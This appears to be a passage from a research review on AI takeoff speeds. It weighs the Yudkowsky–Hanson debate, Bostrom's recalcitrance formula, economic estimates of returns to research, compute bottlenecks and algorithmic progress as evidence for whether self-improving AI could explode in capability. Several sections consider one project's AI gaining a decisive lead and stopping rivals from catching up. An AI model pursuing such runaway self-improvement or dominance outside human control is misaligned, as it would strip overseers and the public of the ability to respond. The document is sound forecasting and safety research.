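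Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of the work, because they made text easier to edit but could not improve the thinking behind it. Suppose a tool makes one task 50% more efficient. If that task accounts for 5% of a team's performance, the team improves by 2.5%, but if it accounts for half, the team improves by 25%.

The reply accounts for Engelbart's failure but doesn't show that an AI would succeed. A 25% gain from a 50% improvement is still a return of only one half. If later rounds did no better, the gains would shrink as in Chalmers's halving sequence, and performance would level off at about 2.4 times its starting point. An AI that did all its own research would avoid this loss, but it could still run into diminishing returns.

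Hanson's main objection applies even if k is well above 1. If better software helps everyone equally to write still better software, no project gains a lead. A project that keeps its improvements secret gives up the revenue from selling them. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* makes the similar point that self-improvement gives one project a growing lead only if it produces faster progress than anything the project's rivals can do by other means.

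Some historical evidence supports Hanson. The ancestors of modern humans displaced nearly all their competitors, but in the regions he cites, invading farmers contributed only about 20–50% of the later population, and the rest descended from locals who had copied them. Western Europe, where industry began, had about 18% of the world's people in 1500 and has about 4% now. He estimates that starting the Industrial Revolution multiplied Western Europe's share of descendants by less than 2.5, though its share of wealth rose more. He thinks the first movers' advantage has shrunk because information now spreads more easily and economies depend on one another.

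Three transitions are very few from which to infer a trend. Yudkowsky thinks AI projects resemble species more than trading nations. China can grow faster than Australia by importing existing knowledge, but chimpanzees never caught up with humans because they could not borrow human genes. In 2011 he argued that AI teams mostly wrote their own code and could gain little from one another's systems.

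How much a head start matters also depends on k. Suppose two projects are a week apart and share nothing. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is only about 5% ahead. If it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable and might be able to stop the other project from catching up. So anyone who expects very high returns has reason to expect a single winner, whereas moderate returns would give rivals time to copy, buy or steal the improvement.

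States, as well as small teams, could gain a lead. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* notes that Hanson's arguments don't cover a state that begins with a large share of the world's research and can keep secrets. The first American and Soviet nuclear tests were four years apart, which would be a very long time in a race between self-improving machines. Hanson regards the wartime bomb project as an anomaly and points out that later attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers did not work for long.

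*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces fifteen reasons Hanson gives for finding a local explosion unlikely. Hanson argues, for example, that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, that better algorithms seem to depend on better hardware, and that intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work. He compares the scenario to a "super-villain comic book plot". Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works cited give much weaker support than Hanson's confident phrasing implies. Several of the reasons also describe AI that could not yet do research, so they are better evidence about how people improve machines than about how machines would improve themselves.

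### Christiano's weaker self-improvers

Christiano accepts that AI will eventually speed up its own development and that runaway growth may follow. But in *Takeoff speeds* he argues that his claim that weaker versions come first also applies to self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should precede an excellent one, so research should accelerate gradually.

As in Fermi's pile, a k of 0.5 would be too low to sustain a chain reaction, but it would still double the effect of every improvement people made. A k of 0.8 would multiply the effect by five, and a k of 0.9 by ten. If k rises gradually, AI research should speed up dramatically before the process can sustain itself.

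Yudkowsky thinks a single redesign could make k jump from 0.1, where AI adds only about 11% to human progress, to 1.1. More computing could also raise k, as more uranium does in a reactor, if a careless group ran a promising system on a hundred thousand times as much hardware. His example from nature is the human brain, whose gross anatomy looks much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain's, although the two species' achievements are very different.

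Christiano responds that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival in forests, not for skill with technology, so small changes that would have made them much better inventors could go unused. AI companies, in contrast, deliberately search for systems that do useful research, and would adopt a half-working one as soon as it paid for itself. This reply is strong for a large, competitive industry, but it would be weaker if half-working systems were useless or if a developer kept them to itself.

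Even then, his argument is stronger against a sudden jump than against a quick rise. If k climbed smoothly from 0.5 to 1 over ten years, governments and rivals would have time to respond. If it did so in six months, weaker self-improvers would still come first, but few people would have time to use them.

### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the same question in terms of effort and difficulty:

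rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. If people do all the design work, and both their effort and recalcitrance stay constant, the system improves by the same amount each month. The calculation changes after crossover, when the system does most of the design work itself.

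Suppose it does all of it, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, I, which starts at 1. Let recalcitrance start at 10 and measure time in months, so that the system initially improves by 10% a month. Recalcitrance could then stay at 10, fall as 10/I or rise as 10 × I:

| Month | Rising recalcitrance | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
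| 3 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.82 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of change is I/10, so intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every 6.9 months. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the rate is I²/10, so the growth exponent is 2 and the equation has a finite-time singularity at ten months. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate. In general, if recalcitrance grows as I^a, the growth exponent φ is 1 − a.

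The formula is thus a version of the growth equation, and any conclusion drawn from it depends on how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance might be low around human level, because the system might use spare computers, learn from the vast amount of text people have already written, or gain a lot from one missing insight. These gains could produce a burst of progress, but each could run out. A system can read the existing internet only once, and the insight after the missing one may be harder to find. The formula also assumes a scale on which doubling intelligence doubles useful design effort, which is close to assuming the proportionality thesis.

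### Thorstad's objections

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he knew of nobody who had defended an intelligence fizzle seriously and at length. The philosopher David Thorstad has since come close in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are implausible and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough evidence for them.

Thorstad begins by placing the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, because sustained acceleration in machine intelligence would be extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky would answer that predicting a fizzle is also a claim about an unknown curve, and that nothing suggests improvement should become much harder just above the human level. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain of a fizzle. But a sceptic need only say that k is unknown, while a forecast of an explosion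 requires k to stay high over a wide range.

Several of Thorstad's other objections concern limits on growth. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One slow step can hold back a whole process, however fast the others become, and computers need energy and materials. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can accept these points and reply that the limits may lie far above human ability, or that AI may increase research effort faster than the problems get harder. Whether they are right is an empirical question.

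Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has typically brought only linear growth in what machines can do. Yudkowsky himself notes, for example, that exponentially more computing gives a fixed chess program a roughly linear rise in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. If intelligence behaves like this, even very rapid growth in the supply of chips would produce slow progress.

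There are two difficulties with this. First, Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. It is as unclear here as it was for Chalmers whether the rating or the odds corresponds to "intelligence". Second, software improves alongside hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, the later program Deep Rybka played far better than Kasparov with about a quarter of the operations per second of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him in 1997.

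But people made those improvements, and did so faster once programmers began to share code. Yudkowsky concedes that the success of open-source chess programs moved him significantly towards taking Hanson's scenario seriously. The history of chess programs is therefore evidence against Thorstad's claim that capability grows slowly, and for Hanson's claim that progress comes from many contributors.

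### Observations that would separate the sides

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumptions as curves relating effort to results, then say which curves the historical record rules out. On the disputed premises, future observations could do some of the same work:

| Premise | Would favour a fast, local takeoff | Would favour slower or shared progress |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on reinvestment | With chips and staff fixed, each AI-made improvement leads to another at least as large | Successive improvements shrink |
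| Size of insights | One change in design brings large gains on most tasks | Gains come from many separate changes |
| Spread of improvements | The leader's capability doubles several times before rivals catch up | Rivals catch up within one doubling |
| Weaker self-improvers | AI adds little to research until just before it dominates | AI's contribution passes slowly through moderate levels |

Language models provide some evidence for each side. They depend on the transformer, a fairly simple network design from 2017, which looks like one large insight. But turning it into today's systems took years of engineering and huge increases in computing, which seems to fit Hanson's account better.

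A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* credits Yudkowsky with expecting that developers would mostly retrain their systems and reuse little from older ones. The commenter also credits Hanson on another point, because the most useful systems at the time relied heavily on imitating human experts. Neither point settles how quickly a lead would disappear, since companies that never exchange trained models can still read one another's papers and hire one another's staff.

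Returns on reinvestment matter most, because high enough returns could make one project dominant even if its rivals were only days behind. These returns are hard to observe while people still contribute much of the research and companies keep buying chips. But economists have measured how much additional research each improvement takes in fields where people do the work, including computer chips and software.

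## Diminishing returns to research and the threshold for acceleration

Economists who measure how much research each improvement takes often start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. If A is the level of a technology and L is the number of people working to improve it, Ord writes the equation as

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The power λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6, because some researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The power β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve a technology at half the percentage rate once it is four times as advanced.

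If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth exponent is 1 − β, so growth slows whenever β is above 0. Steady growth requires L^λ to rise as fast as A^β, which happens when the technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. This ratio is the return to research:

r = λ / β.

A return of 2 means each doubling of research effort doubles the technology twice. Effort is cumulative, so hiring twice as many people doesn't immediately double a technology.

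### Chips and the US economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across several industries. Its best-known example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a constant growth rate of 35% a year, according to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020). Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

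The return to research on chips is high, even though the rise in research effort looks like evidence against any kind of explosion. Research effort rose eighteenfold over about four decades, or roughly 7% a year, while chip density grew 35% a year. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of chip density. Ideas did get harder to find, but slowly compared with how much they improved the chips.

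The figure is very different for the US economy as a whole. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year, but productivity (output beyond what extra workers and capital explain) grew by only 1.41%. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives a return of 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues estimate about 0.32. At a return of 0.32, productivity doubles about once for every three doublings of research effort.

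Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the US figures and found only weak support for this estimate. Productivity and research effort rose together so steadily that 67 years of data contain only about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent observations would. The data don't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference. That is hard to believe, but research spending divided by wages is quite possibly a poor measure of the effort that raises productivity, in which case the ratio of 0.3 would mean little.

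### When a technology supplies its own researchers

Better chips and higher productivity do not directly create researchers, but better AI could. Let C be the stock of chips and A be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research, effective labour is L = C × A. Jones's equation then becomes

rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

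In the software loop, AI improves AI algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. The growth exponent φ is then 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above 1. So r, which economists can estimate from human research, seems to determine whether the loop accelerates.

Some authors, including Ord, use r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of the return to research. The two quantities cross 1 at the same point but can differ greatly elsewhere. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the return to research is 6 and the exponent is 1.5.

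In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers. The number of researchers only doubles each time, so these doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

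The return to research, r, is close to a measurable version of Yudkowsky's k. Doubling the chips brings r doublings of efficiency, which supply r doublings of labour, which bring r² more doublings of efficiency, and so on. If r is 0.8, efficiency eventually doubles four times (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + ...), so extra chips can have a large effect even below the threshold.

### How sharply progress accelerates

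When efficiency doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Suppose the first takes six months and β is 0.5. The table shows the total months needed for three values of λ:

| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 times | 11.6 | 12 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 32 times | 26 | 30 | 35 |
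| 10 | about 1,000 times | 45 | 60 | 84 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 67 | 120 | 251 |

With r at 1.2, the equation has a finite-time singularity after about 90 months. The first ten doublings take 45 months, during which the doubling time falls only from six months to three. With r at 0.8, ten doublings take 84 months. The first two doublings take less than a month longer with r at 0.8 than at 1.2, so crossing the threshold of r = 1 doesn't produce a sharp speedup right away. The difference becomes dramatic only if r stays above 1 for many more doublings.

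The return also doesn't determine the pace by itself. If λ is 0.06 and β is 0.05, r is again 1.2, but ten doublings take 58 months, because each is less than 1% shorter than the one before. When research effort and technology have both grown exponentially, researchers can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data. That ratio can be evidence that progress would accelerate, but it doesn't determine how quickly.

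The speed of progress when AI takes over the research can matter more than whether progress then accelerates. Eth and Davidson give an example in which AI capacity first doubles in three days and r is 0.9, so progress slows from the start. Capacity still doubles 30 times in the first year, which is about five years of progress at the 2025 pace. The second year brings about 1.5 years of progress at that pace, and the third about one.

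### Estimates from chess and other software

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort, as in the chip example. This is accurate only if both have grown steadily for long enough to settle into a constant ratio. Erdil and colleagues use Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually detailed records, to show how inaccurate the estimate can be otherwise.

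They converted Stockfish's gains in playing strength from 2013 to 2024 into gains in efficiency, and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives a return of 2.4. They then fitted Jones's equation with random fluctuations and occasional jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to use a neural network. This gave a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The two estimates differ by a factor of about three and fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. The second estimate is better, but it is still too uncertain to rule out a return of 1.

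For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing on the subject. They began with a very wide range of possible returns, from about 0.03 to 38, and used the data to narrow it:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
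| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Fast progress doesn't imply a high return to research. Efficiency in computer vision doubled eight times as often as in linear programming, but the estimated return is only about a third higher, because the number of people publishing on computer vision also grew much faster. All four median estimates are above 1, but only the range for satisfiability solvers lies entirely above it, and most of those solvers don't use deep learning, which modern AI depends on.

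### From computer vision to self-improving AI

Eth and Davidson treat the computer vision figure as the most relevant of these, but argue that it leaves out much of what makes AI software better. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4 when computing power keeps growing, and between 0.5 and 2 when it is fixed. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60%, assuming that AI has automated AI research, hardware stays fixed from then on, and people do nothing to slow progress.

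Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjust the same starting figure step by step:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other methods improve AI after its main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
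| Researchers can't exploit new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They then divide and multiply 1.2 by three to get a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Spreading probability evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale puts about 58% of it above 1, so they estimate a roughly 60% chance that progress will accelerate after full automation. This estimate reflects their judgement about a suitable range as much as any measurement.

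Small choices in the second step have a large effect on the final estimate. Davidson and Houlden cite machine learning experiments that suggest multiplying the starting figure by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest about 2.5, and they choose 2. With everything else the same, using 1.7 would have made their final estimate almost exactly 1, while using 2.5 would have made it 1.5.

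### How quick and how large

Davidson and Houlden turn these returns into a forecast by imagining an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This is 900 times as much mental work, but they expect software progress to speed up by a factor of only 2 to 32 at first, with a median of 8.

Jones's equation helps to explain the gap. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 and assume that progress depends equally on mental work and on computing power for experiments. Thirty times as many researchers then speed up progress by a factor of 2.8, while researchers who think 30 times as fast speed it up by a factor of 5.5. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't cause researchers to duplicate each other's work. Together the two effects give a factor of about 15, which they lower because earlier AI systems would already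 have made some of the easiest improvements.

Their simulations also put a ceiling on software and let r fall steadily to zero as progress approaches it. With the number of chips fixed, they find:

| Amount of AI progress at recent rates | Probability within one year | Probability within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, an OpenAI model that struggled to stay coherent. The forecast is that AI able to match human researchers would probably improve by a comparable amount within a year. This would be extremely fast, but far slower than the hours or weeks Yudkowsky once suggested.

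The one-year figures depend surprisingly little on acceleration. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of total progress corresponds to six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speed-up would produce this much in a year, and their range for the initial speed-up implies about a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold. The same calculation gives a 17% chance of ten years of progress in one year, very close to the result of the full simulation.

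Acceleration matters more for the shorter bursts. A constant speed-up would have about a 21% chance of producing three years of progress in four months, compared with 41% in the simulations. It could not produce ten years of progress in that time, which would require a sixtyfold speed-up from the start.

The ceiling is the most speculative part of the model. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training AI to do research will take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They then guess how much better than human learning the best possible method could be, considering factors such as better teaching material and the physical constraints on brains. They conclude that software could become between a million and 10 million billion times more efficient. In a reply to readers of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*,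 one of the two researchers agreed that even this range might be much too narrow. A wider range would make the most dramatic outcomes more likely, but would also allow for progress that ended sooner.

### Problems with measuring progress and effort

All these forecasts rely on rough measures of progress. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the efficiency of training computer vision systems doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI estimated 16 months from the computation needed to reach one fixed level of performance. Assuming the same research effort, OpenAI's figure would lower the return from 1.4 to about 0.8.

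Training efficiency also differs slightly from the quantity that the threshold requires. The equation L = C × A gives the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run, whereas a more efficient training method only reduces the compute needed to create them. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this, but reply that the two kinds of efficiency improved at almost the same rate in OpenAI's study, and that developers can use more efficient training to build larger and more capable models. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the crucial number depend on how much a more capable model adds to research, which nobody has measured well.

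Effort is at least as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the return for language models using the number of published papers on language processing as the measure of effort. Their median estimate was above 1, with wide uncertainty. But this count misses research in other fields that language models also draw on. Residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network, came largely from computer vision research.

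Ho and Whitfill also tried using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 as a measure of research effort. By this measure, effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, which gives a return of about 0.95. The measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did. Including it would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise the return, perhaps back above 1. They had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although the arrival of models trained to reason step by step may have accelerated the improvement.

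### From human to machine researchers

Even a perfect estimate of r for human researchers might not apply to machines. Economists developed Jones's equation for economies in which effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that an intelligence explosion would increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years, far beyond the range in which anyone has tested the equation.

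The value of λ in particular might change. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to duplicate less work than people do, because they could share what they know much more easily. But thousands of copies of one model might tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ. In the worked example above, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 turns acceleration into a slowdown.

A larger problem, which Ord found, is that such models treat better AI as if it were just more AI. Ho and Whitfill note that even unlimited copies of GPT-2 would have done little for research. More intelligence might raise the return far above what human data suggest. But intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence would lower the return.

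The threshold at r = 1 also applies only if AI does all the research. In 2026, people still did much of it, and Cunningham and colleagues found in a rough calibration that the feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though growing stronger.

Ho and Whitfill think statistics from past research have little more to offer, and recommend experiments. A company could, for example, give different researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much each group improved its algorithms. This would test the assumption that does most to divide them from Davidson and Houlden. When computing power for experiments stops growing, Davidson and Houlden lower r by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power makes up about two thirds of the input to AI research, and argue that fixing it should cut r by two thirds. Putting their cut into Davidson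 and Houlden's calculation would lower the final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5. Even that assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, and if they can't, a high return to research would not be enough for an explosion, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

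## Bottlenecks in compute, human tasks and parallel work

Computing power for experiments is one of several inputs that could run short and weaken the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues also list data, human labour for tasks AI can't do, and chips for running AI researchers and training new models. A shortage matters less if a company can use more of another input instead.

### How easily one input replaces another

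Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose that AI research combines labour L and experimental computing K with equal weights, and that both start at 1. A standard formula for its output is

output = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Now let labour rise a hundredfold while computing stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, the inner powers are −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. If σ is 2, the inner powers are 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. The same extra labour barely doubles output in one case and multiplies it by thirty in the other. Other increases in labour give these results:

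| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 20 | 316 | about 25,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing limits output however much labour is added, but that limit can be far above current output. If σ is 0.83, a tenfold increase in labour raises output nearly as much as it would if σ were 1. The difference becomes large only after labour has grown by a factor of thousands.

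In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out how σ changes the condition for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, a return to research above 1 is enough, as in the simple model. If σ is 1, the return multiplied by labour's share of the research input must exceed 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill cut the return by two thirds.

If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, no matter how high the return to research is. If ideas keep getting harder to find, research effort approaches its ceiling while each improvement takes more effort than the last, so progress eventually slows. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

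### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. If computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers and a company can easily replace one with the other, it should buy much more computing per employee. With σ at 2, for example, doubling wages relative to the price of computing should quadruple computing per employee. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make computing a weak bottleneck.

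Whitfill and Wu then replaced the second input, the amount of research computing, with the number of near-frontier experiments that computing could support. They did this because researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the company's largest models, which keep growing. Better algorithms don't raise this number if the company also uses them to train more advanced models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). In the theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

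The two answers differ because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of computing falls tenfold and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much as before. Companies devoted a growing share of their budgets to computing during these years. If they needed computing in general, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. If they needed large experiments, they were paying more for something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

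The data don't settle which description is right. The first estimate uses somewhat better data, but it changed when Whitfill and Wu accounted for the size of training runs, which shouldn't have happened if it were correct. The second depends on the very rough assumption that every company spent a third as much on research computing as on training every year, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

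The first estimate is also less secure than its standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold and implies an eventual ceiling. The data cover four companies, and the wages are partly pieced together from job advertisements, so it is hard to rule out either a severe bottleneck or almost none.

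### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that limited computing power would probably not stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages. Critics had pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the two inputs are weighted equally, this would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. The wider range of economic estimates implies limits between two and a hundred times the present speed.

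Forethought considers a limit below ten implausible, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement. A stronger point is that economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.

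The formula gives strange results at such extremes. Since it treats the inputs symmetrically, σ = 0.5 also means that unlimited computing could at most double the output of a fixed staff. Applied with equal weights to a laboratory with a few graphics cards in 2012, it would have implied that a modern data centre could at most double the same staff's output.

Better algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips: if an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many at a given level of capability. Sceptics reply that progress depends on the number of experiments near the frontier. But training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so fewer such experiments have been possible, and Forethought points out that progress didn't slow down. This counts against the extreme view that progress depends only on that number. It doesn't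 show that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips, because the total computing available for research grew enormously over the same period.

The note's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. It gives a very tentative 10–40% chance that AI software improves by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. On this view, limited computing power would slow the later stages of an explosion more than the early ones. The table supports this only roughly, because a thousandfold increase in labour already achieves three times as much when σ is 1 as when it is 0.83.

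There is now some direct evidence that AI can use experiments more efficiently. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results. Each AI system or human expert had 40 hours on one powerful chip to work on an AI research problem, and a separate AI wrote all the code. On these tasks, the best experts needed about 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

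This advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But it measures how quickly a system reaches a given score. The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the advantage of the two systems they tested roughly halved, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Skilful design evidently saves computing on small problems with clear scores. Since every task was meant to fit on one chip, the test can't show how much computing better design would save when an idea has to work in a very large model.

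### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Even after adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement at small scale.

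Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that grow with the size of the training run. The largest was the change from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. In small runs the transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as the LSTM, but the gap widened as performance improved. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from this change. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text adds another factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

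If the stock of chips stops growing during the software loop, developers can no longer increase the gains from such algorithms by training with more compute. They may also have trouble finding new ones, because an algorithm that is far better at large scale might look mediocre, or even worse than existing methods, in a small experiment.

It also casts doubt on estimates of the return to research, since some apparent software progress may result from growing training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer variant that developers train with more and more compute without changing its design. Its efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The same design therefore seems to show rapid software progress or none, depending on which model it is compared with.

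One reply is that small experiments can reveal these effects if researchers compare several model sizes. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with models of under 30 million parameters, tiny by modern standards. Their second example concerns how to divide a training budget between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used a series of smaller models to work this out, but their recommendation turned out to be wrong at larger scales, partly because the models they tested were too small.

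The 352-fold estimate is an extrapolation far beyond the models in the experiments and is sensitive to small errors in the measured trends. The analysis also stops in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models to reason. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes testing whether algorithms that work in small runs also work in large ones. A decisive test would require a training run at the frontier, which very few organisations can afford.

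### Tasks that still need people

Even with enough chips for experiments, AI might be unable to do some of the research. The simple model leaves out this problem because it treats an improvement in AI as an increase in the amount of AI.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) instead divides research into many tasks, all necessary, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on them per unit of computing. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough.

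To see why efficiency alone isn't enough, suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing for them. People can then concentrate on the rest, and research output can rise to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what they would achieve alone. In this formula σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value from an economic model of automation, because nobody has measured it for AI research. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output only about sixfold. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. AI therefore has to keep taking over more tasks, or the remaining human work will hold everything back.

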